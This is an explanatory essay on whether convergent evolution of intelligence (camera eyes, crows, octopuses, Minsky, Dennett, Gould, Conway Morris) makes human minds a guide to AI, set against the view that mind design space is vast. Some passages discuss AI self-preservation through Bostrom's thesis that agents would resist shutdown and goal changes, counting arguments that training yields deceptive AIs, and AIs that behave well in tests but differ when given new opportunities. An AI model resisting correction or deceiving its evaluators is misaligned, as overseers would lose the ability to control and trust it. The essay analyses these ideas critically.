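# Convergent evolution of intelligence and the range of possible minds

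## Possible minds and convergent evolution: the background

People who try to predict how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will behave disagree about how much they can learn from existing minds. Human beings are one odd case and a poor guide to AI if a mind can be almost anything, but human and animal minds may be a much better guide if intelligence keeps evolving in similar forms. The case for similar forms rests largely on animals such as crows, octopuses, dolphins and apes, which evolved intelligence separately and share many abilities. The dispute draws on ideas and terms from philosophy, evolutionary biology and machine learning.

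### Mind design space

The subject's central image, a space of possible minds, comes from a 1984 paper by the British philosopher Aaron Sloman, "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds". According to the summary in *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014), Sloman wanted to study the similarities and differences between "behaving systems" rather than sort the world into things with minds and things without. He expected to find gaps between minds rather than a smooth continuum, and no single line dividing minds from everything else. He proposed surveying what different minds can do and trying to explain the results by the "virtual machines" at work in them, meaning their organisation at the level of software. *The Space of Possible Minds* (Shanahan, 2018) uses Sloman's phrase to cover the animals of this planet, extraterrestrials, creatures that could have evolved but never did, and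 every form of AI that engineers might build.

Writers on AI risk usually speak of mind design space, meaning the set of all possible ways a mind could be built. They focus less on the structure of the space than on its size and how little of it humans occupy. Yampolskiy quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, describing a map on which one tiny circle holds all humans, a larger but still tiny circle holds all biological life, and minds in general fill the rest. According to an entry on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this writing appeared, it is easy to miss how small the human region is because we can safely assume that a stranger feels anger and sadness, sees and hears, and speaks a language. Those assumptions hold because our ancestors faced particular conditions, and they need not hold for an alien or an AI. *The Superintelligent Will*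 (Bostrom, 2012) illustrates how little humans differ by comparing the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. Their personalities seem vastly different to us, but an anatomist examining both brains might be unable to tell which was whose.

The space of possible minds is infinite, taken literally. Yampolskiy treats every mind as a program, and therefore as a number. To prove that there are infinitely many, he imagines a mind with a favourite number, then a copy whose favourite is one higher, and so on without end. The proof is valid, but the minds it adds differ only trivially. An infinite space could still contain rather few kinds of mind, and we can't infer from its size which kinds evolution or engineering is likely to produce.

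### Convergence, homology and the camera eye

Convergent evolution is the separate evolution of a similar trait in lineages whose common ancestor lacked it. The usual explanation is that the lineages came under the same selection pressure, a feature of the environment that makes some variants leave more copies than others. Homology is similarity due to inheritance from a common ancestor. The same pair of organs can show both, so McCune and Schimenti (2012), in *Using Genetic Networks and Homology to Understand the Evolution of Phenotypic Traits*, ask researchers to state the level at which a homology holds. The wings of birds and bats are homologous as forelimbs, which their common ancestor had, but not as wings, which evolved separately. The same distinction applies to intelligence. Crows and apes both inherited a vertebrate brain, so even if their intelligence is convergent, much of what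 underlies it comes from a common ancestor.

Camera eyes are the textbook case of convergent evolution. Vertebrates and most living cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) focus light through a lens onto a retina, a sheet of light-sensitive cells, although their last common ancestor had no image-forming eye. The two kinds of retina are wired differently. In vertebrates, light crosses several layers of cells before it reaches the photoreceptors, the cells that detect it, while in cephalopods it reaches them directly. The vertebrate retina also contains neurons that process the image before it leaves the eye. Gavriouchkina, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A single-cell atlas of the bobtail squid visual and nervous system*, looked for such neurons in a squid by recording gene activity in 98,537 single cells from its eyes, brain and blood. They found none in the retina, but the optic lobes,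 a pair of large brain regions that receive signals from the eyes, held 26 major cell populations, most of them neurons. Cephalopods therefore appear to do in the brain some of the image processing that vertebrates do in the eye. This fits a suggestion by the anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal, who a century ago called the outer part of the optic lobe the "deep retina".

The two eyes look more alike at the level of genes. More than 60% of the gene transcripts in the octopus eye have counterparts in vertebrate eyes. Some of that overlap would exist between any two animal tissues, so Yoshida and Ogura (2011), in *Genetic mechanisms involved in the evolution of the cephalopod camera eye*, tried to remove it by discarding genes that are also active in the simpler eyes of the nautilus and the scallop. This left 5,707 candidates for a role in the cephalopod camera eye, and they found counterparts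 in vertebrate eyes for 1,571 of them. Even this smaller number probably overstates the resemblance, because genes for general cell work, such as making and transporting proteins, are prominent among them.

The best-known shared gene is *Pax6*, one of a handful of regulatory genes that can make a fly grow an extra eye. *Pax6* is older than the last common ancestor of vertebrates and cephalopods, but McCune and Schimenti explain that it acquired its role in building camera eyes separately in each lineage. Biologists call it deep homology when separately evolved traits develop from the same inherited genes or cell types. Gavriouchkina and colleagues detected only faint *Pax6* activity in the photoreceptors of adult squid. This is weak evidence against a role in building the squid's eye, because a gene that helps to build an eye in the embryo need not stay active afterwards. Their comparisons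 with chickens, mice and flies suggest that the common ancestor already had two types of photoreceptor and two types of visual neuron. If so, both lineages started with some of the same cell types.

Inherited parts may not be the whole explanation. Jiang, Pennell and Sallan (2026), in *Phenotypic complexity determines the predictability of molecular convergence*, modelled a new organ whose traits depend on the activity of 50 regulatory genes. If *x* is the list of activity levels, *C* is a table of each gene's effect on each trait, and *z* is the list of trait values for the best possible organ, evolution has to arrive at an *x* that satisfies *Cx* = *z*. When selection acts on only a few traits, infinitely many combinations of gene activity satisfy the equation, so separate lineages can reach the same organ by different genetic routes. With as many traits as genes, there is at most one solution.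 In simulations, 20 lineages began with different patterns of gene activity, and their final patterns were more alike when the target organ was more complex. The effect weakened when *C* could evolve too. All the lineages started with the same 50 genes, so the model bears on how animals come to use a common inheritance in the same way, and much less on whether minds with nothing in common would converge.

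Convergent eyes do not always use the same genes either. Eyes evolved at least nine times among cnidarians, the group that includes jellyfish. In *Comparative Analysis of Convergent Jellyfish Eyes*, Picciani, Berger and colleagues (2025) compared three species from lineages that evolved eyes independently and found that gene activity in the eye-bearing tissues was mostly specific to each lineage.

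### How long the lineages have been apart

The longer ago two lineages split, the less of their present similarity can be inherited from a common ancestor. The last common ancestor of humans and dolphins was already a mammal, with a mammal's brain. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived much earlier, and many biologists think it had only a simple network of neurons.

Dates for such ancestors come mostly from molecular clocks, which use dated fossils to convert the genetic differences between living species into time. For birds, *Earliest amniote tracks recalibrate the timeline of tetrapod evolution* (Long, Niedźwiedzki and colleagues, 2025) collects 30 such estimates and adds new fossil evidence. For cephalopods, there are two rival sets of dates, one from *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa* (Carlisle, Yin and colleagues, 2024) and one from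 *Re-evaluating molecular clock maximum age calibrations revives pre-Ediacaran divergence estimates for animals* (Lole Durbin, Anttila and colleagues, 2026). The cetacean figure is a rounded range for the early branching of the placental mammals.

| Animals | When their line parted from the human line | Source of the date |
|---|---|---|
| Cetaceans (whales and dolphins) | roughly 80–100 million years ago | round range |
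| Birds | about 319 million years ago by molecular clocks; about 355 million or earlier by footprints | Long and colleagues |
| Cephalopods | about 570 million years ago, or about 670–690 million | Carlisle and colleagues; Lole Durbin and colleagues |

The 30 molecular estimates for birds lie between 308.5 and 334.7 million years. They agree well with the oldest accepted skeleton from the reptile-and-bird side, the small animal *Hylonomus*, for which *The Making of Calibration Sausage* recommends a minimum date of 318 million years, but this is not independent support because the clocks are calibrated partly with those same fossils. New evidence comes from an Australian slab, probably 354 to 359 million years old, with clawed footprints that Long and colleagues attribute to an early relative of reptiles. If they are right, the split had already happened by then.

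The disagreement over cephalopods is about what missing fossils can prove. The figures in the table are for the ancestor of all bilaterians, the animals with a left and a right side. Our line split from the molluscs at about that point or somewhat later. A molecular clock requires both a minimum age for a group and a maximum age, when the group did not yet exist. Carlisle and colleagues based their maximum on the Weng'an fossils of China, which are about 587 million years old and very well preserved but include no certain animals. Lole Durbin and colleagues then studied a very similar set of fossils from Mongolia, equally well preserved and with several of the same species. It has no certain animals either, yet it formed less than 550 million years ago, when animals were definitely alive elsewhere. This is a strong reason to distrust the Weng'an maximum. The older dates are also insecure,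 because they depend on maximum ages that come from absent fossils too, and moving the maximum by 240 million years moved the estimate for bilaterians by 120 million. On either account, humans and octopuses have been evolving separately for more than 550 million years.

### Abilities, mechanisms and motives

Two minds can be alike in their abilities (what they can do), their mechanisms (how they do it inside) or their motives (what they want for its own sake). Songbirds and humans can both learn complex sounds, an ability that evolved separately in each. Their mechanisms are also partly alike, because *FOXP2*, a gene with a role in human speech, also has a role in birdsong. *Four principles of bio-musicology* describes vocal learning as a deep homology for this reason. But a shared gene does not show that songbirds and humans learn by the same method. To show that, researchers would want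 to compare representations, the patterns of internal activity by which a brain or network encodes something, such as a note or a face.

Motives are harder to observe than behavior. A bird that feeds its chicks and a woman who feeds her child behave alike, but they share a motive only if each wants her young to thrive, and the bird might just be responding to an open beak. Much of the argument about AI goes wrong by treating evidence that two minds can do the same things as evidence that they want the same things.

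### Final goals and instrumental goals

Writers on AI risk discuss motives mostly in terms of goals. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only as a means to something else. For most people, money is an instrumental goal.

Bostrom built two theses on this distinction. According to the orthogonality thesis, an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. A brilliant planner's only final goal could therefore be to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may have no room for complicated goals, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also says the thesis is about what is logically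 possible, not what would be easy to build, so it does not show that strange goals are likely.

According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals will pursue similar means. An agent with a goal for the future can usually do more to achieve it if the agent still exists then, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own survival. It should also resist changes to its final goals, because a future self with different goals would work toward those instead. Bostrom claims this for a wide range of goals and situations, but not all. For instance, a program that can duplicate itself may place little value on preserving any one copy.

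This is also a convergence claim, but about means rather than ends. It doesn't depend on evolutionary history, because the similarity comes from the logic of planning. Humans seem to value their own survival partly for itself, whereas an artificial agent might protect itself only while doing so served another purpose. The two motives could be hard to tell apart from behavior alone, so an AI system that resisted being switched off would not thereby show that it had a humanlike motive.

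### How present AI systems come about

Developers build present-day AI systems such as chatbots by first training a neural network to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous body of mostly human writing. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the system produces answers or actions, people or programs score them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

The first stage creates copied likeness, which is humanlike behaviour that an AI system has because it was trained on what humans wrote or did. This kind of resemblance hardly arises in the animal cases. Squid, for example, did not get their eyes by imitating vertebrates. But a language model that apologises for a mistake was trained on many human apologies, so its apologies are not evidence of convergence unless someone can rule out copying.

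## The view that possible minds are too varied for humans to be a guide

If minds can differ in an enormous number of ways, someone who has met only human minds knows very little about minds in general. The best-known statement of this view is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008). People often asked Yudkowsky what AIs would be like and what they would do, which he called a trick question because it assumes that AIs form a natural class. Humans form one because they share a brain architecture, but "AI" covers every other way of building a mind, and Yudkowsky compared it to a word for everything that isn't a duck.

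His map has more regions than the version Yampolskiy quotes. Humans are a dot inside an ellipse of transhuman minds, which may be much smarter than us but are still people in a sense we would recognise. Posthuman minds, meaning anything a transhuman might grow into, surround the ellipse. The rest of the sphere holds minds in general, including AIs too odd to count even as posthuman. The sphere is inside a larger space of optimisation processes. Natural selection is near the bottom of that space, because it produces complex designs without being a mind.

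Bostrom drew a similar picture four years later, with human minds as a small and fairly tight cluster. He thinks we overrate the differences between people because we have only other people to compare them with. His example is the similarity between Hannah Arendt's brain and Benny Hill's, though he grants in a footnote that seemingly small differences can have profound effects on brain function. How far apart two minds are also depends on what one measures, since two people with nearly identical brains may want opposite things, and an AI with nothing like a neuron might still want something familiar.

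The view is strongest as a warning against predicting what other minds would do by imagining ourselves in their place. According to Yudkowsky, this is mostly how people come to believe they know what any mind would do. For example, someone who would soon tire of counting sand may conclude that no intelligent machine could spend its existence doing so, even though a machine would feel bored only if something in its design produced boredom.

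### The petunia and the restaurant menu

Yudkowsky supported this view with an example from biochemistry. ATP synthase, an enzyme that makes the fuel cells run on, is essentially the same in animals, plants and bacteria. It has hardly changed in two billion years, because so many other genes depend on it that a mutation usually breaks something. Two AI designs may have no such shared inheritance, so they might be less alike than a human and a petunia.

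Phil Goetz, commenting under the post, agreed that the space of possible minds is very large but thought this argument for it was invalid. He said ATP synthase is a building block, like a Lego brick, and the same bricks can make very different things. He parodied the argument by reasoning that because every English document contains the word "the", two literary works from different countries might be less alike than *Hamlet* and a restaurant menu. One reader replied that Yudkowsky's point was about history, because evolution locks parts in place once other parts rely on them, a constraint AI designers don't have. Another asked why two works from different cultures couldn't be as different as *Hamlet* and a menu. Goetz answered that they could be, "but usually aren't".

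Goetz was right about the enzyme. Petunias have it and have no minds, so it can hardly be what makes human minds alike. The reply about history is also correct that AIs lack our ancestry. But things without a shared history can still be similar, as the lenses of squid and human eyes are, so we can't tell from history alone how different two AIs will usually be.

### What the count proves

In the post's most quoted argument, Yudkowsky considered only minds that could be specified in a trillion bits or less. A string of a trillion bits can take 2^1,000,000,000,000 forms, a number about 301 billion digits long. He concluded that any claim about all these minds has "two to the trillionth power chances to be falsified", while a claim that at least one of them has some property has as many chances to be true. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment,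 gives a version with a billion binary design choices, which allow 2^1,000,000,000 designs, a number with about 301 million digits. By comparison, Yampolskiy estimates that about 100 billion humans have ever lived, a twelve-digit number.

These figures are too high as counts of minds, because most strings of bits encode no mind and many others differ only trivially. That probably makes little difference, since even a minute fraction of such a number is enormous. The problem is the word "chances", which wrongly suggests that minds break rules independently of one another. If they did, and each of *N* minds had probability *p* of breaking a rule, the rule would hold for all of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is practically zero unless *p* is extremely small. But if a rule follows from logic, *p* is zero for every mind.

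A commenter's example of such a rule is that no computable mind, whatever its size, can work out for every possible program whether the program will eventually stop. This claim has as many chances to fail as any other, but it never will. The commenter admitted that it tells us little about minds, because it is true of everything, minds or not. Yudkowsky's wording allows for such cases, since he says only that some mind somewhere has "almost any kind of logically consistent property".

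He gave a better argument the next day, in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008). Take any mind that accepts a certain argument, and suppose that one of its transistors outputs +3 volts at the moment it accepts. We can then describe a nearly identical machine in which a little grey man climbs out of a trapdoor under that transistor at the same moment and sets the output to −3 volts. The second machine rejects the argument, so no argument persuades every possible mind. This proof needs only one altered copy, not an enormous number of possible minds. One reader objected that hardly anyone believes in arguments that would persuade even irrational minds, and that the serious claim is about every sufficiently rational mind. The thought experiment does not refute that claim if tampering with the transistor also makes the machine less rational.

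The count and the grey man are both arguments against claims about every possible mind, such as the claim that any AI must come to share our morality. Neither shows which minds people are likely to build, because that depends on how people build them. In the first post, Yudkowsky advised against generalising over all of mind design space, whether by saying that all minds do something or that none do. He wanted people to ask instead what a particular mind would do as a result of how it was made, and he never treated AI in that post as a random draw from that space.

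Arbital's entry also says that the large number of possible minds does not rule out claims about most minds. It adds that if most minds seem likely to have an unwelcome property, designers may still be able to find an unusual design without it. Bostrom lists three ways to predict what a superintelligent AI will do. We might know which goal its designers intended and trust that they succeeded. If they copied a human brain into software, we might expect the copy to keep some human motives. Or we could ask which means would serve almost any goal.

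### What counts as a mind

Another reader of the first post complained that Yudkowsky never defined "mind". Yudkowsky counted a human brain as a mind but not natural selection, and was unsure about AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. The reader suggested dropping the word. In the post, Yudkowsky had already dismissed the idea that anything unlike us is "by definition" not a mind. When one reader doubted that the space of minds exists, another answered that it exists as a useful abstraction, like the set of all integers.

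The missing definition matters because a looser definition of "mind" makes the space of possible minds larger. Commenting on the second post, Goetz argued that Yudkowsky was using "mind" for something like any computable function. He thought it should mean a control program that lets an agent accomplish goals in the real world, which rules out a great deal. A mind that has to look after itself must meet further conditions, and one that competes with other minds for resources must meet even more. Goetz suspected that, under all these conditions, sufficiently intelligent AIs might vary less than humans do. He added that leading AI researchers once looked for minds in the very large space of programs built from Boolean logic, which he believed contained none.

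Goetz did not estimate how many possible minds each condition rules out, so his suspicion that AIs would vary less than humans remains a guess. His conditions also limit abilities more directly than final goals. A mind that competes for resources has to be good at getting them, but it could want them for almost any purpose.

### Thirty choices

The effect of convergence is easier to see in a much smaller space. Suppose a mind's design consists of thirty binary choices, which gives 2^30, or 1,073,741,824, possible designs. Suppose also that a mind works well only if twenty of those choices go one particular way. Only 2^10, or 1,024, intelligent designs remain. This requirement excludes more than 99.9999% of the space, and an observer who studied several intelligent species would find them alike in those twenty respects out of thirty.

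If those twenty choices concern memory, planning and learning, while motives are among the other ten, the observer has learned nothing about the motives of the next intelligent mind, because even strong convergence in ability is no evidence about choices that ability leaves open. Under the orthogonality thesis, final goals are largely among these open choices, at least as far as logic is concerned. Someone who wants to infer humanlike motives from humanlike abilities must therefore show that some choices about motives are among the twenty, perhaps by arguing that a mind without curiosity would never learn enough to become intelligent.

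The remaining 1,024 designs also need not be equally likely, because the method of building minds can favor some over others. Suppose exactly one design matches humans on all ten open choices, and each choice is made independently. If each choice had a 50% chance of going the human way, the probability of a full match would be 1 in 1,024. If the method raised that chance to 90%, the probability of a full match would be 0.9^10, or about 35%. If the method lowered it to 10%, the probability would be 1 in ten billion.

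### From counting to probability

Yudkowsky did base a prediction on the size of the space of possible minds in a different post, *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* (2008). He predicts that if we meet aliens, they will not have a sense of humour. He calls this an "antiprediction" because, although it sounds bold and specific, humour takes up only a narrow slice of mind design space and he is merely betting that the aliens fall outside it. The bet may well be a good one, but it also assumes that whatever produces intelligent aliens doesn't favour that slice, and the narrowness of the slice doesn't show that.

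There is also no neutral way to draw a mind at random. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a later LessWrong post, explains why using Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the edge, and we draw a random chord, a straight line across the circle. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? If we choose its two endpoints at random on the circumference, the answer is 1/3. If we choose a random radius and a random point on it, then draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius, the answer is 1/2. If we choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle, it is 1/4. There are infinitely many chords in each case, and the probability depends on how we choose one. A "random mind" is at least as ambiguous, since we could choose randomly among programs, brain structures or goals.

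Neural networks are a real case where counting possible designs gives the wrong prediction. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) responds to the argument that training will probably produce deceptive AIs because there are more possible deceptive AIs than honest ones. It describes a network that learned to add two four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million such sums, with 19,999 possible answers, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit all the examples. Almost all of these functions give wrong answers nearly everywhere else, yet researchers found that the trained network could add numbers it had not seen. Networks can also learn bad solutions. In other experiments, researchers deliberately trained networks to do well on their training examples but no better than chance on new ones, and these networks were often close to the good ones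 that ordinary training finds.

This is strong evidence that training is more likely to produce some of the designs that fit the data than others, but it is weaker evidence about motives. The researchers could check the network's answers on new sums, whereas two AIs with different final goals may behave identically in every test and differ only when one gets an opportunity the tests did not include.

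Defenders of the wide-space view can still use the count to argue about who has the burden of proof. A commenter on *Counting arguments in AI safety* accepted that no way of weighting minds is uniquely correct, but argued that almost any weighting gives friendly goals a tiny share unless someone puts very specific information into it. The post's author replied that, of all the DNA sequences that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse, probably only a minute fraction would produce legs, and most would produce blobs of brain or other thinking machinery. Yet a selection process that keeps producing legs is not very hard to set up. The author did not claim that the same is true of friendly goals, and thought nobody really knows how hard it would be to create a process that reliably produces AIs that don't kill us.

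## The view that intelligence keeps taking similar forms

The example of the thirty choices left open how many features of a mind intelligence fixes. Some philosophers, biologists and computer scientists think it fixes a great many, so that separate histories keep producing similar minds. Some make only the weak claim that similar abilities recur, others the middle claim that similar mechanisms recur, and others the strong claim that similar motives recur. People first made most of these arguments about aliens and later applied them to AI.

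### Minsky on talking to aliens

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985) that intelligent aliens would think much as we do, so we could converse with them if they wanted to cooperate. He gave two reasons, economy and sparseness.

Minsky's argument from economy starts from the fact that every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials. A scene with 50 features, each either present or absent, can take 2^50 forms, about a quadrillion. An animal that remembered only whole scenes would almost never meet the same one twice, so it could learn almost nothing from experience. An animal that divides scenes into objects can recognise a familiar predator in an unfamiliar place. If it also understands cause and effect, it can work out which actions might change what happens next, and if it has goals, it can break a hard problem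 into easier ones. Minsky could not prove that every intelligence must use the ideas of objects, causes and goals, but he knew of no alternative with comparable power.

Sparseness means that some ideas have no close substitutes. Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow worked through the simplest Turing machines, which are abstract computers that follow a short list of rules. Among the first few thousand, some stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all repeatedly made a string of symbols one symbol longer, which is a form of counting. Minsky concluded that any different way of counting must be far more complicated, so a mind that evolves from simple beginnings will come across ours first.

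Arithmetic is also hard to change in small ways. If we leave out the number 4 and let 2 + 2 equal 5, then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9. Once we have repaired everything else, we have only given the old numbers new names. If we treat 139 and 145 as the same number, then 6 has to equal 0, and 4 + 5 equals 3. Minsky called such systems useless for keeping track of real things. That is a little too strong, since clocks use one (five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock), but such a system wouldn't work for counting sheep. His explanation is that a short list of rules can have an enormous number of consequences, but there are very few short lists. If we change one consequence, we are unlikely to find another short list that produces all the rest.

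Minsky's experiment is better evidence about Turing machines than about brains. Lengthening a string is easy for a machine that writes symbols on a tape, and a search through simple chemical networks might find something else first. Minsky called his arguments "very weak". He expected sparseness to fail for complicated ideas, which have many variants, and he thought his conclusions might hold only for the early stages of mental evolution, when creatures still worry about survival and control of the physical world.

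Minsky's argument was also much more about concepts and methods than about motives. An alien could have our concept of a goal without sharing any of our goals, so Minsky had to assume that the aliens wanted to cooperate. He came closest to proposing a shared motive when he included self-awareness among the ingredients of intelligence, arguing that a problem-solver has to look after its own welfare.

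The philosopher Nicholas Rescher doubted that we could count on sharing even science with aliens. In *Extraterrestrial Science*, he argued that science is an interaction between nature and the beings who study it, so their bodies, senses and societies help determine what they find. He thought we should presume that alien science would be beyond our understanding. In *Do aliens do physics?* (2026), the physicist Daniel Whiteson similarly suggests that aliens might understand time and causality differently, or develop technology without any theory behind it.

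Minsky and Rescher agree on more than it first seems. Rescher accepts that aliens would study the same nature we do, and Minsky accepts that very advanced aliens might be unintelligible to us. Minsky is most convincing about counting, which almost any creature that manages supplies would find useful. Rescher is more convincing about physics, since humans were intelligent long before anyone had a theory of gravity.

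### Forced moves and good tricks

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used Minsky's sparseness principle in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) as part of a more general account of why evolution repeats itself. In chess, a move is forced when the rules allow others but any competent player can see that they lose. Dennett thought that life has forced moves too. Complex molecules break down over time, so every organism must take in fresh material and energy. It also needs a boundary between itself and everything else, or it would waste effort trying to preserve the whole world.

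A good trick is less compulsory, but so useful that many lineages evolve it. Plants do well without eyes, but an animal moving through clear, well-lit air or water does much better if it knows what lies ahead, and vision provides that information efficiently and accurately. Dennett would therefore expect moving creatures on other planets with transparent atmospheres to have eyes, though he allowed that an accident of history might prevent a lineage from evolving them.

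Such accidents can also make a feature common even when it isn't a good idea. Dennett's example is the QWERTY keyboard. The keys of early typewriters jammed, so the designers separated letters that often follow one another. By the time the jamming stopped, too many people had learned the layout to change it. Dennett suspected our five fingers are a similar case. A visitor who saw only vertebrates might think a law of nature required five digits, although vertebrates simply inherited them.

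To separate these cases, Dennett asked what would surprise us about aliens. We would expect them to know that 2 + 2 = 4, because any other answer is wrong. But if they wrote the number four as "4", we would be astonished and conclude that they had somehow been in contact with us, because countless other shapes would work just as well. Counting in tens falls in between. Aliens with ten fingers might well do it, but the Maya had ten fingers and counted in twenties. Two independent searches through a huge space of possibilities will hardly ever end in the same place unless there is a reason to go there. When we find a detailed likeness and can think of no such reason, we should suspect copying.

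We often don't know whether there is a reason for a trait. Dennett admitted that five fingers might turn out to have advantages nobody has noticed. His forced moves are also conditional, because a creature has to make them only if it has a particular goal and lives in particular circumstances. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis has the same form, and both concern the means to a goal.

### The tape of life

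The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould was the best-known opponent of the convergence view. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), he imagined replaying the tape of life from the time of the Burgess Shale, a Canadian fossil bed more than 500 million years old. He expected a completely different set of animals, very probably with nothing like human intelligence, because he thought luck had largely decided which early lineages survived. Gould accepted that physical laws limit how organisms can work, but he thought those limits were broad and that history settled the details within them, including whether anything like us would appear. American Scientist's *Cambrian Conflict* (1998) called his interpretation "highly contentious".

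George Gaylord Simpson, a leading evolutionary biologist of the twentieth century, attacked speculation about humanlike aliens in a 1964 article, "The Nonprevalence of Humanoids". According to Conway Morris (2003), in *The non-prevalence of humanoids?*, Simpson granted that the universe is so big that many planets must have life, even if habitable planets are scarce and life seldom starts on them. But he denied that the history of life on Earth tells us what happened on the others. "If the causal chain had been different, Homo sapiens would not exist", he wrote, as quoted in the online encyclopedia daviddarling.info.

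That is surely true of our species, but it doesn't settle whether a different chain would have produced some other intelligent creature. Simpson considered that possibility and was pessimistic about it, as was the biologist Ernst Mayr. According to the educational website Counterbalance, Mayr judged six of the eight conditions for a successful search for alien intelligence highly improbable.

Simon Conway Morris had studied the Burgess Shale fossils himself and drew the opposite conclusion from Gould's. His book *Life's Solution* (2003), which includes a chapter responding to Simpson, argues that something like a human was bound to evolve. He later extended the argument in *The Runes of Evolution*. The University of Cambridge's *Map of life predicts ET. So where is he?* describes his claim that limbs, brains and intelligence are "almost guaranteed" on any Earth-like planet. Conway Morris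 does not deny that history matters. Biology "travels through history", he writes, "but ends up at much the same destination". He could therefore agree with Gould that a replay of evolution would take a different course, but disagree about where it would end.

Conway Morris supports his view with the large number of traits that have evolved repeatedly, and with the claim that only an "infinitesimally smaller fraction" of evolution's more than astronomically many possibilities work. The second point proves little by itself, because a minute fraction of an enormous space can still be large and varied. In the imaginary library of every possible book that Dennett uses as an example, books in grammatical English are vanishingly rare but cover every subject. The repeated cases are much better evidence, but only about the traits that evolved repeatedly.

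The two sides also make very different guesses about probability. Conway Morris remarks that even if the dice came up right only once in 100 throws, there would be a great many intelligences like ours. If six of Mayr's conditions were independent and each had one chance in ten, the chance of meeting all six would be one in a million. Nobody has the data to choose between such figures. In an exchange published in Scientific American, the biologist Richard Dawkins took a middle position, calling humanoids "fairly improbable", partly because an inevitable outcome should have happened more than once on Earth.

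Conway Morris acknowledges that the lack of any sign of alien civilisations is awkward for his view. "We should not be alone, but we are", he says. He treats this as a paradox, but someone less committed to his view could treat it as evidence that at least one step on the way to a spacefaring civilisation is rare. He later told a symposium in Tokyo that other animals will never match human powers of abstraction. The astrobiologist Dirk Schulze-Makuch points out in Air & Space's *Are Humans Freaks of Nature?* that this seems to conflict with *Life's Solution*. The two positions are compatible if intelligence evolves easily up to the level of a crow or a chimpanzee and rarely goes further, but then we could learn little from convergence about minds at or above our own level.

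### Which parts of a mind recur

In *Contingency and Convergence* (2020), published under the name Russell Powell, the philosopher Rachell Powell asks whether mind is a historical accident or something we should expect on any living world. The answer depends on the feature. Powell agrees with Gould that the basic body plans of animals could easily have been different. But senses that form images, and brains that use them to track objects in space, evolved separately in vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods, so Powell expects minds of that general kind to be common in the universe. By contrast, Powell thinks the capacities behind cumulative culture, in which each generation adds to what the last one knew, depended on accidents and are probably very rare.

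This view is more cautious than Conway Morris's and easier to defend, because it requires separate evidence for each feature. It also makes it harder to use animals as a guide to advanced AI. Science, technology and written language all depend on cumulative culture, so the features of our minds that matter most for the comparison may be ones that evolution seldom repeats.

All these arguments assume that we can recognise the same ability in very different animals. Flexible behaviour is the usual evidence for complex abilities such as planning, but simpler processes can often explain it. In *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* (2017), Mikhalevich, Powell and Logan reject the rule of always preferring the simpler explanation. They argue that researchers should also consider an animal's ancestry and way of life, which can make a complex ability more or less likely.

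Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, see a more basic problem. Psychologists start with a list of human abilities, such as planning and self-control, then look for them in other species. Some have called crows "feathered apes", which treats apes as the standard. Barton and Barrett also doubt that we can separate thinking from the senses and movements of a particular body. Regions of the human brain that process vision also take part in attention, working memory and handling numbers, so it is hard to say where seeing ends and thinking begins. If thinking depends this much on the body, animals with very different bodies should have different minds.

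Their objection counts more against the middle claim than against the weak one. If a crow and an ape both select a tool they will need later, they can be doing the same thing in practice, whatever goes on inside them. But "planning" may be one word for several processes. In that case, the weak claim means only that some animals solve the same problems, and we could not use it to predict how they would behave when the problem changes.

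### The step from animals to AI

Writers who apply convergence to AI mostly argue that brains and computers face some of the same problems, and that these problems have few solutions. In *Evolution of Brains and Computers*, Solé and Seoane (2022) contrast this idea with the technology writer Kevin Kelly's prediction that engineers will create "artificial aliens" that think in ways we cannot. They find several similarities between brains and machines that suggest few designs are possible.

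One example is the threshold unit, the basic element of the first artificial neural networks. It adds up its inputs, giving some more weight than others, and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. In symbols, unit *i* switches on when Σ*w*ᵢⱼ*S*ⱼ > *θ*ᵢ, where *S*ⱼ is 1 if unit *j* is on and 0 if it is off, *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection and *θ*ᵢ is the threshold. The unit behaves roughly like a neuron because Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts modelled it on neurons in the 1940s. Solé and Seoane acknowledge that some similarities come from such borrowing, but they add that the gene networks that control a cell also respond in a threshold-like way, and those did not evolve by copying neurons.

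The wiring example is more persuasive. Brains and computer chips both have to fit a great many connections into a small space, and both follow a pattern called Rent's rule. A block of *N* elements has roughly *C* = *kN*^*p* connections to the rest of the system, where *k* is the average number of connections per element and *p* is between 0 and 1. With *p* = 0.5, a block with 100 times as many elements has only ten times as many outside connections. Chip designers had their own reasons to keep wiring short, so this looks like a real convergence of mechanism. But the convergence is in layout, and chips with the same layout can run entirely different programs.

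*The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) argues that the similarities between animal brains can't be a biological accident, because engineers keep rediscovering them, or a product of engineering habits, because they evolved first. The paper concludes that evolution and engineering are subject to the same constraint, the need to predict efficiently with limited resources. The argument leaves out a third possibility, copying, both in how engineers design AI systems and in the data they train them on.

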